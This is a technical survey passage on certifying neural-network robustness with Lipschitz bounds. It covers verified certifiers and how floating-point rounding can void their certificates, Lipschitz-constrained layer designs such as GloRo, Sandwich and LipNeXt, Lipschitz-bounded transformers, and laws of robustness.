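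Another fault made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. The third fault came from floating-point rounding. For a network with weights of about $10^{-38}$, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every input at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, bounds each norm by Gram iteration and tracks the error whenever it rounds a number. It computes square roots with a method that approaches the answer from above. The proof still takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms.

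These guarantees reduce the number of certificates only slightly. For an MNIST classifier trained for certification, with eight hidden layers of 128 units, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. The main drawback was the running time, which reached 19 hours when computing the norms for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

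### Rounding inside the network

The verified certifier assumes that the network itself computes without rounding, but real networks use floating-point numbers. Rounding can make the scores of two inputs differ by a small fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the network that a computer runs has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Murray searched for failures of this kind in certificates from Tobler and colleagues' program. In three networks that use 32-bit numbers, Murray found them at radii from about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. AlexNet's radius of $2\times10^{-7}$ is in this range, so rounding could invalidate its certificate. Murray found no failures in the three networks at the radii people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3.

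That changed when Murray added a million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the function almost unchanged. The Lipschitz bound does not depend on the biases, so it stays the same. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the huge intermediate values cause rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The altered MNIST classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to classifiers for CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, produced 370 and 204 false certificates.

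Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error. To certify a radius $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\hat f_i(x)-\hat f_j(x)>L_{ij}\,\varepsilon+E_0+E_\varepsilon$$

for every other class $j$, where $\hat f$ is the network as the computer runs it. The argument first passes from the computed scores at $x$ to the exact ones, at a cost of at most $E_0$. It then uses the Lipschitz bound to reach any other input within the radius, and returns to the computed scores there at a cost of at most $E_\varepsilon$.

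The spectral norms appear in the rounding terms too, because each layer can magnify the errors of the layers before it. If the product is loose, so are these terms. To tighten them, Murray also runs the network with 64-bit numbers and measures the rounding error at $x$ and the lengths of the hidden vectors. The table shows the share of test images certified, whether or not the prediction is correct.

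| Test set and radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its input vectors have large norms, about 207 times the certified radius. The rounding terms grow with the input norm, while the term $L_{ij}\,\varepsilon$ depends only on the radius.

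Murray also replaced the exact fractions in the Gram iteration with 64-bit numbers whose error has a proven limit, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds. The mathematical results have machine-checked proofs, but the program that applies them does not.

### Why a better estimate is not enough

At a fixed margin, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound. For the three-layer MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues, replacing the product bound of 26.78 with the semidefinite bound of 17.88 raises the radius at a margin of 10 from 0.26 to 0.40. For AlexNet, LipDiff reduced the bound by 73%, which would make the radius about 3.7 times larger, but certifying a single brightness step at a margin of 10 would require a radius 20,000 times larger.

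Fazlyab and colleagues used their semidefinite bounds to compute a certified radius for every correctly classified MNIST test image. The networks had three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 units and a test accuracy of 97%. The paper reports useful radii for networks trained with two robust procedures, one of which uses adversarial examples. In networks with one hidden layer, both procedures gave smaller Lipschitz bounds than ordinary training, so the useful radii are due partly to training and partly to the better estimate.

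Even the exact Lipschitz constant may be too large to certify a useful radius. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer MNIST network, the product was 4.5 million, which certifies a radius of $1.6\times10^{-6}$ at a margin of 10. The search found an input with a Jacobian norm of 107.8, so no valid global bound can be lower, and the $\sqrt2$ formula can certify a radius of at most 0.066 at the same margin. That is about 42,000 times the radius certified by the product, but still far less than the 0.3 that Tobler and colleagues used for MNIST.

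A global constant also reflects the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from the input being certified. For example, the score difference of a two-class classifier might have slope 1 around an input and slope 100 in a distant region. If the difference at the input is 1, the decision boundary may be 1 unit away, but the global constant certifies a radius of only 0.01. The certified radius equals the distance to the boundary only if the difference changes at its maximum rate all the way there. A local Lipschitz constant can remove this slack.

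A certified radius cannot exceed the input's distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues note that in many trained networks, an imperceptible change to the input can alter the prediction. No estimation method can certify a useful radius at such inputs, because the boundary is too close. They conclude that training has to move the boundary away from the data as well as produce a network with a known Lipschitz constant.

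### Verification and randomized smoothing

Complete verification avoids the looseness of the product by analysing the network itself. Given an input and a radius, a complete verifier either proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction or returns one that does. Repeating this at different radii narrows down the true distance to the decision boundary. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the running time can grow exponentially with network size.

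Incomplete verifiers save time by approximating the set of outputs that the perturbed inputs can produce. Murray compared the Lipschitz certifier with one of these, GPUPoly, on five image classifiers trained for certification. The Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-time calculation of the norms. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Without the rounding terms, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41% for GPUPoly and 36% for the Lipschitz certifier, and on Fashion MNIST it was 49% and 80%. GPUPoly's test was easier, because it certified a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball.

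Randomized smoothing replaces the original classifier with a new one that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the original and returns the most common answer. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius. The method only needs the original classifier's answers, so it works for a network of any size, structure or Lipschitz constant.

| Method | Work per input | Guarantee |
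|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | one forward pass, after computing the norms once | certain, but the radius may be far too small |
| Complete verification | a search that may take exponential time | certain, with a counterexample if the proof fails |
| Randomized smoothing | many forward passes on noisy copies | holds with a chosen probability, for the smoothed classifier only |

For an ordinary network as large as AlexNet, complete verification is infeasible and the product certifies almost nothing, but randomized smoothing still works. The user has to replace the original classifier with the smoothed one, run many forward passes for every prediction, and accept a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

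## Training networks so that the product is nearly tight

Many different sets of weights can usually give a network nearly the same function, but the product bound can differ between them. For the diagonal pair, with weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(3,0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,3)$, the product bound is 9. If both matrices are instead $\sqrt{1.5}$ times the identity, the function is the same and the bound is 1.5, the true Lipschitz constant. An ordinary training loss depends only on the function, so it is equal for both sets of weights. Adding the product bound to the loss as a penalty makes the loss lower for the second set.

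Kuang and colleagues argue that when a network has more parameters than it needs, training can lower the product of spectral norms with little effect on the function. Their proof covers only deep linear networks.

Some functions, such as the one the ten-unit network computes, leave no such room. Its slope changes by 1 at ten different points. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each change requires one or more units, and the absolute values of their incoming weights times their outgoing weights must sum to at least 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument given earlier, every such network that computes this function has a product of at least 10. Getting below 10 requires changing the function, adding layers or using another activation.

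### Putting the product into the loss

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and others proposed in 2018. The method computes a global Lipschitz bound $L$ during training and adds $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon L$ to the score of every class except the correct one. The correct class then wins only if its original margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon L$, which is the condition for a certified radius of $\varepsilon$. Training can meet this condition by raising the margin or lowering the bound.

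Leino and colleagues add an extra class instead, and call the result a GloRo net. If $j$ is the predicted class and $L_{ij}$ is the product bound for the difference between scores $i$ and $j$, the extra class has the score

$$\max_{i\ne j}\left(f_i(x)+\varepsilon L_{ij}\right).$$

Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3 and the radius is 0.141. With $L_{ij}=15$, the extra class scores $3 + 0.141 \times 15 \approx 5.1$ and wins, so the network does not certify the input. With $L_{ij}=10$, it scores about 4.4 and loses. The extra class is never the correct label, so the usual cross-entropy loss penalizes correct but uncertified predictions as well as wrong ones. Lipschitz-margin training also penalizes classes whose boundaries are far from the input, but training with the extra class does not.

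Leino and colleagues proved that a global Lipschitz constant can in principle certify the same points as local ones, even though it reflects the steepest slope anywhere. If local Lipschitz constants certify a radius of $\varepsilon$ at every point of a finite set, any two points with different predictions are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. One can then draw a new decision boundary halfway between them and use the distance to it as the score. This score is equally steep everywhere, so its global constant certifies the same points. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a network, or that the product of layer spectral norms would be tight for it.

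The table compares GloRo nets with ordinarily trained networks and with networks trained by the best earlier method that gives deterministic guarantees. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly.

| Test set and radius | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, GloRo | Certified, GloRo | Certified, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
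| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 0.141 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

The product certified none of the test images for the ordinary networks. In the last three rows, the earlier method trains with local bounds, which are tighter for a given network but take more time and memory to compute.

To measure the remaining slack, Leino and colleagues searched for the steepest slope they could find in each GloRo net and compared it with the product:

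| Test set | Product | Lower estimate of the global constant | Share of the product | Average local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

The product is therefore at most 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 times the true Lipschitz constant for these three networks. It was several orders of magnitude larger for ordinary networks of the same design than for the GloRo nets.

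On CIFAR-10, using the lower estimate in place of the product would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The true constant cannot be below the lower estimate, so no global bound could certify more than 64% for this network. Attacks failed on 69% of the test images. Closing the gap between 64% and 69% would require information about the network near each image, since the network is less steep around most test images than at its steepest point.

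### Layers that cannot increase distances

Designers can also build every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1 throughout training, and the loss only has to enlarge the margins. But a bound of 1 may still be loose, so designers try to keep the layers from shrinking distances too much.

Orthogonal matrices preserve all distances. An early method by Cisse and others adds the penalty $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the loss, which makes $W$ approximately orthogonal. Later methods compute $W$ from an unconstrained trainable matrix $V$. The Cayley transform, for example, sets $A=V-V^\top$ and $W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$, which is orthogonal for every $V$.

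For a circular convolution, one can apply the same formula to the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform. Brau and colleagues note that the resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the network has to compute the convolution in the frequency domain, which requires two Fourier transforms per layer. Another design approximates the exponential of a convolution with a truncated series, which it has to evaluate again for each input.

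Almost-orthogonal layers avoid matrix inverses. They rescale the columns of $V$:

$$W=VT^{-1/2},\qquad T_{ii}=\sum_j\left|(V^\top V)_{ij}\right|,$$

where $T$ is diagonal. To see why $\|W\|_2\le1$, write out $\|Vx\|^2$ as a sum of terms $(V^\top V)_{ij}x_ix_j$. Since $|x_ix_j|\le\tfrac12(x_i^2+x_j^2)$, the sum is at most $\sum_iT_{ii}x_i^2$. Dividing column $i$ by $\sqrt{T_{ii}}$ removes this possible growth. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular, $W$ has perpendicular columns of length 1 and nothing is lost. According to Wang and Manchester, experiments found that training makes $W$ almost orthogonal.

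Other designs include the activation in the layer. A convex potential layer computes

$$h(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b).$$

The layer's Jacobian is $I-2WDW^\top/\|W\|_2^2$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of gates. The matrix $WDW^\top$ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1 and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. The usual rule for residual blocks would give a bound of $1+2=3$.

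SDP-based Lipschitz layers replace the single number $\|W\|_2^2$ with a diagonal matrix $T$ for which $T-W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalues. The same argument works, and the largest weights no longer determine the factor for units with small weights.

### The Sandwich layer in full

Wang and Manchester place the activation between two matrices that they design together:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\phi\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}}+b\right),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I.$$

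Here $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix and $\phi$ is any activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1. To satisfy the condition on $A$ and $B$, start from any square matrix $X$ and any matrix $Y$ of suitable size, and set

$$Z=X-X^\top+Y^\top Y,\qquad A^\top=(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z),\qquad B^\top=-2Y(I+Z)^{-1}.$$

If all of these are single numbers, $Z=Y^2$, and the formula is the familiar way of writing points on a circle as fractions. For $Y=0.5$, it gives $A=0.6$ and $B=-0.8$, whose squares sum to 1. Training changes $X$, $Y$, $b$ and the logarithms of the entries of $\Psi$, all of which are unconstrained.

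The proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz uses the inequality behind LipSDP. Let the input change by $\Delta h$, the values that the units receive by $\Delta y$ and their outputs by $\Delta z$, and write $s=B^\top\Psi\Delta z$. The limits on the slope imply

$$\Delta z^\top\Psi^2\Delta z\le\Delta z^\top\Psi^2\Delta y=\sqrt2\,s^\top\Delta h.$$

Replacing $AA^\top$ with $I-BB^\top$, we can bound the squared change in the layer's output:

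$$2\,\Delta z^\top\Psi AA^\top\Psi\Delta z=2\,\Delta z^\top\Psi^2\Delta z-2\|s\|^2\le2\sqrt2\,s^\top\Delta h-2\|s\|^2=\|\Delta h\|^2-\|\Delta h-\sqrt2\,s\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\|\Delta h\|^2$, which completes the proof.

Wang and Manchester also proved that a feed-forward network satisfies LipSDP's condition for a limit $\gamma$ exactly when a chain of Sandwich layers, with an extra factor of $\sqrt\gamma$ at each end, can represent it. Gradient descent can therefore search all networks whose LipSDP bound is at most $\gamma$ without solving a semidefinite program. This set is larger than the set of networks whose product of layer spectral norms is at most $\gamma$.

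### ReLU and the absolute value

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster et al., 2018) challenged the whole approach by showing that a ReLU network cannot represent even the absolute value function if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1.

A ReLU network cannot compute $|t|$ if each of its weight matrices has spectral norm at most 1. The slope of $|t|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Since no matrix can lengthen a vector, the network reaches this slope only if no activation layer shortens one. Every unit whose value depends on $t$ must therefore stay on throughout any interval around zero, which makes the network linear there and rules out a corner at zero. With one hidden layer, the steepest multiple of $|t|$ that such a network can compute is $\tfrac12|t|$, because the slope changes by at most the product of the spectral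 norms, which is at most 1.

Each corner reduces the steepness somewhat, and these losses can add up over many layers. Leino and colleagues report that Huster and others also penalized the weight norms of a two-layer network on MNIST and got poor results.

In 2019, Anil and others proposed activations that sort. GroupSort sorts the values within groups of units, and MaxMin is the version with groups of two. Both preserve the length of small steps. A network can compute $|t|$ with MaxMin by first mapping $t$ to $(t,-t)/\sqrt2$. MaxMin turns this into $(|t|,-|t|)/\sqrt2$, and the inner product with $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ is $|t|$. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the product of their norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues found that GloRo nets had substantially higher certified accuracy with such activations than with ReLU.

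ReLU can also represent the absolute value in a 1-Lipschitz layer, as long as the limit applies to the layer as a whole. With one unit and $W=-1$, the convex potential layer computes $t+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=|t|$. A Sandwich layer with $B=(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$, $A=(1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $\Psi=I$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. (The Cayley formula needs a square $A$, which adds a second output that is always zero.) This is the earlier network for $|t|$, whose spectral norms multiply to 2. The objection to ReLU therefore holds only when each weight matrix is limited separately.

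Anil and others proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function when distance is measured by the largest coordinate change. Brau and colleagues note that this result does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. In 2025, Murari and others proved a similar theorem for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. Both theorems cover only functions with one output.

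### Cosine and sine activations

Kuang and colleagues went back to penalizing the product but changed the activation. Each unit receives a value $v$ and outputs both $\cos v$ and $\sin v$. The squares of their slopes, $-\sin v$ and $\cos v$, sum to 1, so the activation layer preserves the length of every small step and has no dead units.

The pair of outputs also makes biases unnecessary. A sine unit with bias $b$ and outgoing weight $w$ contributes

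$$w\sin(x+b)=(w\sin b)\cos x+(w\cos b)\sin x,$$

so weights on the cosine and sine can do the job of the bias. Two sine units that cancel because their biases differ by half a period still contribute to the product. When a cosine–sine pair replaces them, the outgoing weights add up to zero and the product is zero too. The activation also has a trainable scale for each unit, which changes the function without changing the bound. Misalignment between layers can still make the product loose, and the penalty has to remove that slack.

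Kuang and colleagues add $\mu P$ to the loss, where $P$ is the product of the layer spectral norms. During training, they regularly multiply $\mu$ by the ratio of $P$ to the desired limit, so $\mu$ grows while $P is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. They compared this method on MNIST with four designs that guarantee the limit by construction, using ten limits between 10 and 100. The table shows the training loss at three of these limits.

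| Limit | Product penalty, cosine–sine | Product penalty, ReLU | Sandwich | Convex potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ |
| 21.5 | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| 100 | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |

The cosine–sine networks had the lowest loss at the seven largest limits, and convex potential layers did at the three smallest. ReLU networks with a penalized product had lower loss than Sandwich layers at the three largest limits. This is surprising because Sandwich layers can represent every ReLU network of the same shape that satisfies the product limit. The difference must come from how well the networks train or from their sizes, not from the tightness of the bound.

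These differences hardly affected test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit. The experiment is therefore evidence about optimization under a Lipschitz limit, not that any method produces better classifiers.

The advantage was clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With their Lipschitz constant limited to 1, measured using a distance that the network also learned, the cosine–sine networks had 12–24% less reconstruction error than principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other 1-Lipschitz designs at best roughly matched principal component analysis.

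### Certified accuracy and its cost

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the highest certified accuracies for networks with a Lipschitz guarantee. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of earlier designs.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Radius 0.141 | Radius 0.282 | Radius 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley convolutions | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
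| Almost-orthogonal layers | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layers | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet, orthogonal convolutions | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Almost-orthogonal layers certify more images at the largest radius than any other network trained without generated images, but have the lowest clean accuracy.

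On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network has two billion parameters. When Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 0.141, its clean accuracy was 57.0% and its certified accuracy 41.2%. When they trained it for a radius of 1, its clean accuracy was 16 points lower, at 41.0%, and its certified accuracy was 22.4%. An earlier network, LiResNet, had reached 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. An ordinary ResNet50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but the product bound certifies almost none of its predictions.

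LipNeXt's weight matrices are orthogonal, and training updates them by multiplying by other orthogonal matrices. The network shifts some of the features by one position, which preserves length and lets neighbouring positions exchange information. These shifts replace convolutions entirely. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a single channel with circular padding, a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. For example, a kernel with two neighbouring entries $a$ and $b$ maps one bright pixel to an output of squared length $a^2+b^2$, and two neighbouring bright pixels to one of squared length $2(a^2+b^2)+2ab$. It preserves both lengths only if $ab=0$.

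On 400 ImageNet classes, widening the layers fourfold raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding images from a generative model fixed it. Brau and colleagues report that other researchers gained about five points of certified accuracy by doubling the CIFAR-10 training set.

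They also warn that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the calculation. The approximate updates slowly make the matrices less orthogonal, and training restores exact orthogonality only once per epoch.

The Lipschitz limit used during training affects the balance between accuracy and robustness. Rescaling the scores of a finished network does not change its certified radii, but Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) found in *LiST* that a network trained with a limit of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a limit of 32. The cross-entropy loss is close to zero only if the scores are far apart, and a limit of 1 keeps them close together. The loss therefore still favors larger margins on images that the network already classifies correctly.

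Chiron and colleagues choose the limit by calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. After each epoch, they lower the limit if the network is overconfident and raise it if the network is underconfident. The method converged to the same limit from four different starting values.

### Transformers with a Lipschitz limit

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a global Lipschitz guarantee. They define the norm of a sequence as the largest root mean square of the entries in any of its token vectors, so their constants are not directly comparable with Euclidean ones.

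Getting any finite bound requires changes to the architecture. They removed layer normalization, divided GELU by its maximum slope of about 1.13, and scaled attention's dot products by $1/d$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. With the last change, attention is 1-Lipschitz for inputs of size at most 1. Each residual block also computes a weighted average,

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\phi(x),$$

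where $N$ is the number of layers. If $\phi$ is 1-Lipschitz, so is the block, whereas $x+\phi(x)$ could double distances at every layer. After each training step, they also reduce any weight norm that exceeds a chosen cap. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly on held-out text.

| Model and text | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
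| 2 million parameters, Shakespeare | about 2 | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters, web text | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million parameters, web text | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 145 million parameters, web text | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model, web text | none | none | 39.4% |

The model with the bound of $10^{264}$ matched the ordinary one only after training on four times as much text. If the weight norms can exceed 1, the hidden vectors can grow from layer to layer. The bound for attention grows with them, and multiplying the layers' bounds compounds the growth.

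Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their large bounds are loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry of any hidden vector was 160 in the model whose bound is $10^{264}$, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. This suggests that the hidden vectors stay far below the worst case, but it does not measure how quickly the model's output changes with its input. Without a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the size of the overestimate is unknown.

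In small networks, the optimizer Muon gave lower bounds than the more common AdamW at the same loss. Each Muon update has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate $\eta$. If training also multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, a weight norm of $1/\lambda$ loses $\eta$ from the shrinkage and gains at most $\eta$ from the update, so it never rises above $1/\lambda$. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, two networks with 45% accuracy had bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, and the one with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

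### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a model has $p$ parameters and fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ inputs each, with a training error below the noise level. Under the conditions of the theorem, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

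A model with about $n$ parameters, roughly the minimum needed to fit the data, therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt d$. Keeping the constant at order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters. For MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$ images of $d = 784$ pixels, the two parameter counts are 60,000 and 47 million, and $\sqrt d$ is 28. The formula omits constant factors and assumes inputs of length about 1.

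The main condition, isoperimetry, requires that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stay within about $L/\sqrt d$ of its average at most inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy it. A function with small $L$ is then nearly constant on typical data, so it is hard for it to fit random noise in the labels. For one fixed function, the chance of fitting the noise at all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-c\,nd/L^2}$ for some constant $c$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law that $L$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

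The product is never below the true constant, so the law also limits how small any training method can make the product, but only for networks that fit the noise. Kuang and colleagues connect the law to the gap between the product and the true constant, because the extra parameters that a smooth fit needs also give training more ways to lower the product without changing the function.

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Without assuming it, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which lacks the factor of $\sqrt d$. About $n$ parameters, rather than $nd$, could then be enough for a smooth fit. Even when isoperimetry holds, it helps only if $L$ is moderate. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that once $L$ exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt d$, the standard Hoeffding inequality for bounded functions,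 which does not depend on $L$, is at least as strong.
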